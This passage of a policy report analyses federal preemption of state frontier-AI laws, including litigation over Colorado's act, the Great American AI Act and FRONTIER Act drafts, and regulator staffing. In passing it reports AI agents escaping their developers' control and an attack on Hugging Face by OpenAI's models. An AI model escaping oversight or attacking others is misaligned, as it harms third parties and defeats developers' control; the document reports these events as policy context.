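| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | Proposed a statement in July 2026; still a proposal in late November |

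None of these steps cancels a state law. Unlike a federal statute, a president's order can only direct officials in using powers that the Constitution or Congress has already given them. This order includes that limit, requiring officials to carry it out "consistent with applicable law".

Each tool therefore depends on the courts or on existing statutes. The task force has to persuade a court that a state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. The Commerce Department can withhold broadband money only as far as the program's statute allows. The FCC would have to show that one of its statutes, which mostly concern communications, lets it regulate AI models. If it succeeded, its disclosure standard would be the most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly disclosure laws.

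Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote days after the signing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC later made the same objection to the FTC's proposed statement, in which the agency argues that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

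The FTC's theory relies on the federal ban on deceiving customers. If a state makes a company alter a model's accurate answers to avoid unequal results between groups, the company might have to mislead its users, which federal law forbids. EPIC replies that the FTC cannot preempt state law. A court could still find that a particular state law conflicts with the federal ban, but the FTC's stated opinion would not bind it. The theory also has little application to the frontier laws, because none of them requires a model to change a truthful answer.

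The threats did not discourage the states much. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and some of the sponsors were Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, dismissed the order, saying her state was "pretty independent". Her bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

### The interstate-commerce argument

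The order's best chance of blocking the frontier laws without Congress may be the Constitution's protection of interstate trade. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) had set out this argument three months earlier in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They wrote that Congress should govern the national AI market, while states should punish harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud. In their view, states do not gain the power to regulate the national market just because Congress has failed to.

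The Supreme Court's 2023 decision to uphold California's pork law makes it harder to challenge state laws for burdening interstate trade. But six of the nine justices wanted to keep the test that weighs that burden against a law's local benefits. The pork farmers could also limit their costs by raising some pigs separately for California, no longer selling there, or passing some of the expense on to customers.

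A small AI developer may have no such choice. Perault and Ramaswamy describe a company that trains a model elsewhere and never does business in New York, but becomes liable under the RAISE Act when another company offers a product built on the model there. A developer that lets anyone download its model could hardly prevent this, even if it banned use in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a 2025 federal appeals court ruling that struck down a Minnesota law on insulin prices because the law controlled sales between companies in other states.

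The argument is weaker against the laws states later enacted. Perault and Ramaswamy were writing about New York's original bill, before Governor Hochul's amendments removed its requirement for safeguards against unreasonable risks. The heaviest remaining duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few startups face them. Most of the leading AI labs are in California, so that state is also regulating many companies within its own borders.

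However, FEE, a foundation that promotes free markets, argued that the frontier laws SB 53 and the RAISE Act were particularly open to challenge because they regulate AI labs before a model reaches the state's residents and give those residents only diffuse protection. A court might agree that a state's residents gain little from a published safety framework, but the test also requires it to weigh the burden, and publishing a framework costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little.

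### Colorado's AI Act

The administration began with Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. The act imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that develop or use AI for decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a job or a university place. Governor Jared Polis signed it but said he was worried about its effect on the industry, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. In 2025, legislators could not agree on changes and instead postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, a working group that Polis supported published a draft replacement.

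xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on April 9, arguing that the act violated its rights to free speech and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. It objected that the act made an exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", according to the Justice Department's announcement. The government's complaint did not mention effects on interstate commerce, the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted. In its first case against a state AI law, then, the administration did not use the argument that would matter most for SB 53.

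Three days later, a federal magistrate judge temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the act, without ruling on whether it was constitutional. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as the task force's first victory. But xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had jointly asked for the pause because the legislature might soon change the law (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

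The legislature did replace Colorado's law, and Polis signed the new version on May 14. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* describes it as a significant scaling back. The new law relies mostly on giving people notice and is due to take effect in January 2027. EPIC objected that it dropped important safety and testing requirements, but noted that some or all of xAI's claims might now be moot.

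The lawsuit still remained open. An order of the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gives xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction after the state finishes its rules for the new law. The state cannot penalize violations that occur before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days after the ruling. The pause could therefore continue past the new law's start date in January.

The federal government was not the main reason Colorado rewrote its act. Governor Polis had doubts about the original act from the day he signed it, he supported the 2025 moratorium, and his working group published its draft before anyone sued. The lawsuit probably added urgency, since legislators faced a June start date and a hostile Justice Department. A state whose governor supported its law would have been harder to pressure. The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July still used the original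 Colorado act as its main example, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Lawsuits in Minnesota and California

xAI did worse in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. Legislators passed the ban by 197 votes to 1 in the two chambers combined. The company sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, and a federal judge refused to block it, first in July and again on September 4. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

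The Justice Department had filed a statement between the two rulings. It took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*. This was an odd case for the administration to enter, because the executive order exempts child safety from the preemption it asks Congress for, and people have used nudify tools to make sexual images of children.

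Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026, and there are practical reasons why. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI now wants a stricter version of it. A company that challenged either law would have to argue in court that publishing its safety plans was an unfair burden, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control that summer.

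A challenge to another California law could affect the laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks, though. AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that this violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that it also forces xAI to give up trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the case is worth following because it may affect other laws. A district court refused to block AB 2013, and in July 2026 California was asking a federal appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. If xAI won on its free-speech claim, a developer could try the same argument against the duty to publish a safety framework.

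### Blocking first and legislating later

Most supporters of the 2025 moratorium said that Congress would block state laws first and write a federal framework later. Bullock argues that blocking state laws first makes the framework less likely.

His reasoning depends on each side having something to trade. AI companies want relief from state laws, and people who worry about AI want federal safety rules. Neither side can easily pass a bill alone, because an ordinary bill needs votes from both parties in the Senate, so they might trade one for the other. Suppose a developer would accept yearly federal audits in exchange for relief from three state laws. If Congress has already suspended those laws for ten years, the developer gains nothing by accepting audits and has reason to lobby against them.

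Bullock adds that a ban would stop Congress, agencies and courts from learning which state rules work. He says a similar ban in the early days of electricity would have left the federal government licensing electricians and deciding where towns should bury their power lines.

Supporters of early blocking argue that bad rules are hard to remove once companies have built their products around them. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, including nearly 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He said that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Frazier and Thierer make the same complaint about four Democratic-led states in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. Supporters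 say Congress cannot wait until it has a complete federal law, because the largest states will have set national policy by then.

Bullock agrees that premature rules can become fixed and that this strengthens the case for acting early. He also accepts that a divided Congress may struggle to override bad state laws one at a time, as it did in the past. But he expects most of the pending bills to fail and most of those that pass to burden developers very little.

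Events in Colorado support Bullock's argument. Companies and the administration criticized Colorado's AI Act more than any other state law, and the state postponed it and then replaced it without ever enforcing it. But this is only one case, and the governor wanted the change. The dispute over state privacy laws suggests that rules would be harder to undo after years in force, with officials and advocates to defend them.

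A moratorium can also become hard to end. Companies that had operated for years without state rules would fight to renew it, and a Congress that had not agreed on a federal law by then might find renewal the easiest choice. A short ban would be less risky, since companies would have a reason to negotiate if state laws could soon return. Bullock suggests a two-year ban on narrow categories of state law, and only after Congress has worked out how it wants to regulate.

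### Attention without national rules

State laws drew federal attention. The moratorium's supporters cited the number of state bills, and the executive order criticized Colorado's act by name. But for most of 2025, federal officials focused on stopping state regulation rather than on the dangers of AI. Congress enacted neither a ban on state regulation nor a safety law, and a year after the executive order, no federal statute had overridden the state AI laws.

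The failures made supporters of preemption willing to offer more. Bullock predicted in November 2025 that a new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with some real federal policy. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress protect children as well as override state laws, and the Great American AI Act went further by pairing preemption with duties for frontier developers.

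If the Senate had kept the moratorium in July 2025, the sponsors of that draft would have had much less to offer the industry in return for accepting audits. Companies had a reason to consider the offer only because the states could still regulate them. The sponsors also made the offer because, under the Senate's rules, an ordinary bill needs votes from both parties.

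## Trading preemption for national rules

In a deal to pass a federal AI law that overrides state laws, companies would get one national rulebook and supporters of regulation would get binding federal duties. Each side compares the deal with the alternative, which is the state laws already in force plus the ones it expects. A state legislature can therefore change the terms of the deal by passing a law or by seeming likely to pass one.

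### An example with invented numbers

To use invented numbers, suppose a developer expects state safety laws to cost it $10 million a year, and advocates of regulation score the protection from those laws at 40 points out of 100. That is $250,000 per point. A single federal rulebook avoids duplicate filings, so it can provide each point for $200,000.

The developer will accept any federal rule that costs it less than $10 million, which is enough to provide up to 50 points of protection. Advocates will give up the state laws for any federal rule that provides more than 40 points. A rule that provides 45 points would cost the developer $9 million and leave both sides better off.

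The table shows what happens if another state passes a clumsy law, which costs a lot and protects little, and if it passes a well-aimed one.

| | Expected yearly cost of state laws | Protection from state laws | Federal rules that both sides prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new law | $10 million | 40 points | Between 40 and 50 points |
| After a clumsy law | $13 million | 45 points | Between 45 and 65 points |
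| After a well-aimed law | $10.5 million | 55 points | None, because 55 points would cost $11 million |

Either law makes advocates ask for more and the developer willing to concede more, so advocates no longer find the old 45-point rule attractive. The well-aimed law leaves no room for a deal, while the clumsy law leaves more, because the developer will concede a lot to be rid of it and advocates lose little by giving it up.

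This is a poor reason to write clumsy state laws. A deal might take years, and people would live under those laws in the meantime. Congress might also override a state law with a weaker national one, as it did with Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food.

The existing frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cost little to follow, so a company would not concede much in a deal to escape them. It would concede more to avoid the laws it fears will come next. Supporters of state laws would also be giving up mainly future laws, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thinks the existing laws matter far less than the ones states would pass without preemption in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

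Both sides are bargaining mainly over state laws that have not been passed, and they may disagree about what those laws will be. If advocates expect ten strict state laws and companies expect none, no federal rule will satisfy both. But a deal is easier than one would expect from the existing laws if companies expect more state regulation than advocates do.

### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to Bullock, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the two argued in an op-ed, published with their draft that June, that AI policy would last only if it was "written by both parties".

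The draft is 269 pages long, and much of it is unrelated to frontier safety. It would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, and pay for AI teaching in schools. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the rest.

The frontier part is based on SB 53, and Bullock finds that it copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, about critical safety incidents. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

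CAISI would also license the private auditors who check whether large developers comply and whether their frameworks are adequate. To do this work, CAISI would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, up from about $15 million now, and could pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, gives both figures and adds that the Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards by regulation.

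Bullock thinks that power to write regulations is the draft's biggest improvement on the state laws. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, and the law gives no agency explicit authority to write detailed rules for audits, so auditors will compete for clients by causing the least trouble. Under the draft, CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and take away a bad auditor's license. California has a similar problem with the frameworks that developers publish. Bullock describes xAI's as a bare-bones document that still complies with SB 53, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

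Bullock concedes that this depends on a Commerce Department that is willing to do the job. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock would still like the powers to be in law, so that officials could use them if a disaster or a near miss changed their minds.

#### What the states would give up

In return, the draft would override any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covers what a company does before deployment, including choosing what to train a model to do, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use AI. Their general laws would also remain in force, and people could still bring common-law claims, such as a lawsuit over a defective product.

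Trahan's office lists the state laws it expects to be affected. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal standards. California would lose both AB 2013, its law on summaries of training data, and part of a law that requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate.

Bullock expects the courts to go further. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so no precedent settles its meaning. But judges reading similar clauses have looked at what a state law does in practice, and he thinks they would do the same here. On that reading, the draft would also override Colorado's rewritten AI act and parts of a Texas law, including a ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Idaho's law on chatbots and children applies to the companies that operate chatbots, but the draft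 might still override it if an operator could comply only by retraining the model.

This made the trade lopsided, because child safety advocates would have lost some of their state laws in exchange for federal rules about biological weapons and runaway models. Bullock says a bill with no child safety provisions should not take on such a powerful constituency. He judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

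The preemption would end three years after enactment, while the federal duties would continue. Trahan's office says the time limit would force Congress to stay engaged. States would probably not need to pass their laws again, because a federal statute that overrides a state law does not repeal it. SB 53 would become enforceable again unless California had changed it or Congress had renewed the preemption. Companies would then have both federal and state duties, more than they have today, so they would have good reason to lobby for renewal.

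#### Who supported it

Technology companies praised the draft and consumer groups criticized it, according to the Miami Herald's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, though ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* counted some of the industry among the opponents. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any bill that put strict requirements on companies. Many observers doubted that the draft would get out of committee.

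Bullock called the framework a compromise in the truest sense, "which means that everyone hates it". He thought some of the criticism was misplaced because most other federal bills on frontier AI require much less, and he asked which bill was adequate if this one was not.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, the sponsors introduced a rewritten version of the draft's frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the same four colleagues who had joined them in June. They never introduced the whole draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) changed both the preemption of state laws and the national rules offered in exchange.

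| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors for every large developer | A yearly compliance audit; also licensed assessors for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
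| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk |
| Main federal official or body | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Orders to halt a model | By court injunction | Also by emergency order of the Secretary of Commerce |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating model development | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
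| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

#### Stronger federal duties

The new thresholds would cover a lab that spends heavily before it earns much. A company that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would have to publish a framework under the bill, but California would not count it as a large developer.

The bill also fixes the part of SB 53 that failed in its first year. A critical safety incident would include any "loss of control" of a frontier model and any theft of its weights, even if no one was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably have counted, although the bill doesn't define loss of control and a developer could dispute that. The attack became public the week the bill was introduced, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited it as the kind of incident that companies should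 have to disclose.

Licensed assessors would decide whether the largest developers had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. No state law in force contains such a test. The test is also vague, because two competent assessors could disagree widely about a new model's benefits or the chance that it helps someone start an epidemic.

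An assessor would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about each recommendation, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Bullock had complained that under the June draft a company might be free to ignore its auditor. The bill partly fixes this by requiring the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but it leaves the content of those rules open.

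Assessors would be almost completely immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had examined. A plaintiff would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This may persuade firms to take on the work, but it removes one of assessors' few incentives to be careful, leaving the threat of losing a license as the main one.

#### Limits on federal power

No state could protect companies from federal orders like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, but the FRONTIER Act would give them some protection. Under the act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but only by a set procedure. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing and go to court.

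The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. It might not have prevented the June order, because an administration could say it was acting for another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. But it would give developers a right to challenge improvised restrictions. After that summer, some developers may want a federal law as much to protect them from the federal government as from California.

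#### Narrower preemption of state law

Bullock had asked for what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which the federal government takes over a subject from the states only where it regulates that subject itself. The sponsors moved a long way towards this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the new clause as matching preemption to the functions the bill occupies, and lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as its targets. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their rules for people and companies that use AI, and control over their own AI purchases. California's law on training data would probably also survive, because most of what it requires is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

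The preemption clause leaves states more room than its sponsors may have intended. It preempts state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but not rules about how safe a model has to be. The clause would not stop a state from requiring developers to build in a way to shut a model down. It probably also would not block two of the measures recommended to Governor Newsom in November, which would let California order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. It would block Newsom's proposals for independent testing and wider incident reporting.

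A developer could still argue in court that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal procedure for emergency orders. It might win, as Honda did in a case about airbags. But companies that want one set of rules nationwide would be relying on judges for the part that matters most to them.

The clause is too broad elsewhere. It stops states from requiring developers to report safety incidents involving any AI model, while the federal duty to report applies only to frontier models. If a smaller model caused a serious accident, its developer might not have to tell anyone. The under secretary could not close the gap by lowering the computing threshold, because the bill only allows increases.

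The preemption could also take effect before several of the federal requirements. It has no start date of its own, so it would apply from the day the bill became law. Large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework, and the incident reporting system could take six months to set up. The duty to hire a licensed assessor would begin a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work. An administration could postpone that duty indefinitely by licensing nobody, while states remained unable to require audits of their own.

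Another dispute could arise because the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers but doesn't define "new". The sponsors plainly mean to displace the three existing laws. California could argue that a duty dating from 2025 is not new, or that a duty identical to the federal one adds no new obligation. A short amendment could settle the question before a court has to.

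#### Reactions and status

The opposition softened between the June draft and the July bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had campaigned against the draft, but it titled its statement on the bill *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Bullock had predicted that truly one-to-one preemption would move most of the AI safety community to support or neutrality. The group's shift from hostility to qualified criticism fits that prediction, though it falls well short of an endorsement.

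Scott Peters, a San Diego Democrat, said the revision showed that releasing a draft for comment had worked. Another Democratic sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, called the bill an imperfect first step, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

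### Rival proposals

The White House published its own recommendations on March 20, 2026. They have no legal force but urge Congress to adopt a federal rulebook, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026). Bregman and Mendelsohn, in *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework*, list six themes: child protection, energy costs, intellectual property, censorship, education and training, and a light federal approach without a new AI regulator.

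None of the six is about catastrophic risk. Congress would override state AI laws that were unduly burdensome or inconsistent with federal policy. States would keep some of their general laws and control over how their own agencies buy and use AI. People worried about children would have received something for giving up state laws, but supporters of SB 53 would have received almost nothing. By the logic of the invented example, those supporters had no reason to accept.

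The Great American AI Act was partly a response to these recommendations. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* described it as answering the White House's call for a federal standard. The Act offered nearly the opposite trade, with much for people worried about catastrophe and little for people worried about children.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed much stronger federal powers, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and government authority to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture",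 meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

Amodei's outline would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, the government could stop a training run only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill includes no waiting period between models. Advocates might reasonably give up a wide range of state laws for the powers in Amodei's outline, because no state could match them. The trade would be a poor one if Congress passed the preemption and then weakened those powers.

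### Choosing how much to preempt

The House text proposed in June would override a broad category of state law for three years, while the one proposed in July would override a narrower category permanently.

A narrow preemption clause has two advantages. People who care about children, artists or workers keep their state laws, so they have less reason to fight a bill about catastrophic risk. Lawmakers can also see what they are trading, because the bill sets a federal duty beside each state duty they give up. The disadvantage for companies is that they would still face most of the patchwork, including state laws on chatbots, hiring and training data.

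A time limit on preemption protects states if the federal rule goes out of date and Congress is slow to amend it. Permanent preemption would be less dangerous under the FRONTIER Act than under a fixed text, because the agency could improve the framework requirements by regulation. But the agency could not lower the thresholds or extend the duties to new kinds of developer.

Time limits also have drawbacks. A company gains less from three years of uniform rules than from a permanent set, so it will accept fewer duties in return. Three years is also a long time in AI. Bullock worried that the June draft would make states miss the years when they were most likely to pass stronger laws, and that Congress might leave the 2026 framework in place indefinitely anyway. Congress could combine narrow scope with a limit of about five years, or let the preemption lapse automatically if the agency failed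 to issue its rules on schedule. The second option would also remove the incentive to delay licensing assessors.

Congress could instead let one state go further, as it does with California on car emissions. Neither House text includes such a waiver. For example, a state could apply to set a tougher incident rule, and the Commerce Department would have to approve it unless the rule made it impossible to comply with federal law. Companies would then face at most two sets of rules. California is the most obvious candidate because most of the leading labs are there. But an administration that disliked the state's politics could refuse the application, or Congress could later revoke the waiver.

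Letting states enforce the federal rules costs companies less than letting states write their own, because it adds enforcers without adding rules. Trahan's office compares this arrangement to the one in a federal law on children's online privacy, and says it means the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Under the July bill, state attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports, then sue a developer for penalties.

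However, they would have to give way once the Justice Department sued over the same violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* pointed out the same weakness in the June draft. A state could resume its case only if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A Justice Department friendly to a developer could therefore file a modest case and settle it cheaply, leaving the state little recourse. Congress could prevent this by letting the state remain a party to the case with the right to object to a settlement.

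A federal floor without preemption would suit advocates best because they would gain national duties and keep every state law. Companies would get little in return, since they would have no relief from state laws, and Republicans have insisted on preemption in every major attempt since 2025. Limits on emergency orders, like those in the FRONTIER Act, might make a floor more attractive to industry. A developer that feared another order like the one in June might accept national duties in return for a fair procedure, even if the states kept their powers.

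### Whether to settle now or wait

Supporters of a deal disagree about when to make one. Waiting could bring better terms, because states have found it far easier than Congress to pass frontier AI laws, and each new law raises the minimum that advocates can reasonably demand. Public concern is also rising as models become more capable. Laws that no legislature would have considered in 2026 may pass in 2028, so advocates who settle early give up their best leverage before it is at its strongest.

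The case for settling soon rests on the risks of waiting. Bullock argues that without a statute, officials will deal with dangerous models case by case, using powers that Congress designed for something else and giving companies little chance to object. He also expects that only the federal government can handle the most serious risks, and that it needs years to build the expertise. If dangerous systems arrive within two years, a better bill in 2029 would come too late to help. Peters made a similar argument in July, warning that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

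Delay can also weaken a future deal, as it did with consumer privacy, because state officials and advocates have more laws to defend as states pass them. Only three state laws cover frontier AI so far, so this is an easy time to replace them.

Whether advocates should wait depends largely on the bill. Waiting was reasonable under the June draft, which would have preempted many kinds of state law during years when states were likely to improve them. It is harder to justify with the July bill, because the three state laws it would displace require little of developers and the federal duties are stronger in most respects. By waiting, advocates would risk losing that gain for state laws that might never pass. The strongest objections to the July bill concern its permanent ceiling and the gaps in timing, and its sponsors could fix both without renegotiating the whole deal.

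Bullock opposed the June draft as written, but he also said that doing nothing indefinitely was no longer defensible. He urged the draft's critics to help improve it or offer a serious alternative.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so Republicans can no longer try to pass a moratorium in a budget bill. For at least the next two years, Congress is very unlikely to block state laws without offering something in return. Advocates who feared losing the state laws for nothing now have less reason to accept a weak deal.

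Companies lost the same possibility. If they want relief from the states, they will have to accept federal duties in return. Their threats also carry less weight. "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favoring safety rules had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

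Democrats still cannot pass the law alone, because they will need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and President Trump's signature. The administration has asked for preemption since 2025 and has never favored heavy requirements for companies. A bill with strict requirements and no preemption would probably fail, even in a Congress that Democrats control. Democrats can now ask for more in exchange for preemption, but they will probably have to accept some of it.

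The change also puts Trahan in the majority and Obernolte in the minority for the bargaining. The House Democrats who rejected the June draft within hours will have much more say over what reaches the floor, but their party will also be responsible for producing a bill, so rejecting one will no longer be enough. WilmerHale (November 2026), in "The 2026 Midterms and AI", expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Investigations could uncover details about incidents that the state laws failed to bring out, which would give a majority that wants strict federal duties evidence before it starts to bargain.

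## Whether there are enough experts for several regulators

A national AI law would need an expert agency to run it, and critics of state laws say states could weaken that agency by hiring the people it needs. OpenAI warned in 2024 that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that California could recruit such experts.

The argument starts from the difficulty of testing AI models. A model's performance depends heavily on the software and tools around it, so testers have to experiment to find the best it can do. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, they then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it really solved a problem or failed because the test was faulty. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires people who know biology.

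Few people have these skills, and AI labs pay them far more than governments do, often partly in company shares. So if California, New York and Illinois each open an office, they must either recruit from the same small group as the federal testing center (CAISI) or oversee frontier models without these experts.

### The case for a single expert agency

The United States has often dealt with a shortage of experts by gathering them in one federal agency. A company that wants to sell a new drug applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where physicians, chemists, pharmacologists and statisticians review the evidence and make a decision that applies in every state. If each state approved drugs separately, fifty teams would have to study the same clinical trials, and most states would struggle to assemble a team.

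The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does the same for reactor safety, but states share some of its other work. Under agreements that Congress first authorized in 1959, about 40 states license the radioactive materials that hospitals, universities and factories use. The NRC checks the state programs periodically. Congress could divide AI oversight similarly, with federal staff testing models and state staff checking that developers have filed what the law requires.

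Both agencies also charge fees to the companies they regulate. These fees provide nearly half of the FDA's budget and most of the NRC's, while CAISI depends mainly on annual funding from Congress.

### How much expertise each law needs

The version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced in February 2024 would have created a Frontier Model Division in California's Department of Technology. Its staff would have reviewed developers' certifications that they were complying with the law, written safety guidance, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and charged fees to cover the division's costs. They could hardly have done this without a good understanding of frontier models.

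Lawmakers dropped the division in August 2024, shortly before passing the bill. They kept a Board of Frontier Models and enlarged it from five members to nine, with seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. The board would have approved rules on which models the law covered and how auditors should work. Developers would have sent their compliance statements to the Attorney General.

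The board would have needed far fewer full-time specialists than the division. Ball and Rozenshtein wrote in June, when the bill still included the division, so their doubts about recruitment apply less to the version that Newsom vetoed.

SB 53 needs even less expertise. The Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries from developers. Its staff do not have to test a model or approve a safety framework, though someone there should be able to recognize an alarming report.

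New York's RAISE Act requires more of its officials. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make and enforce rules. To write good reporting rules, officials have to know what information would show that a model is dangerous. The department can charge large developers for the cost of this work, so it should be able to expand more easily than an office that relies on general taxes.

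Illinois leaves most of the technical work to private auditors, whom developers will pay. This saves the state money but does not reduce the demand for experts, because audit firms need people with the same skills. These firms can probably offer higher salaries than a government, since their clients are among the world's richest companies. The White House accord's December deadline for hiring auditors has made the demand more urgent. Illinois will also need officials who can recognize a careless audit.

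### What governments spend and pay

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and a loan from a federal technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. Running only basic tests and setting baseline standards would cost $26 million. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027.

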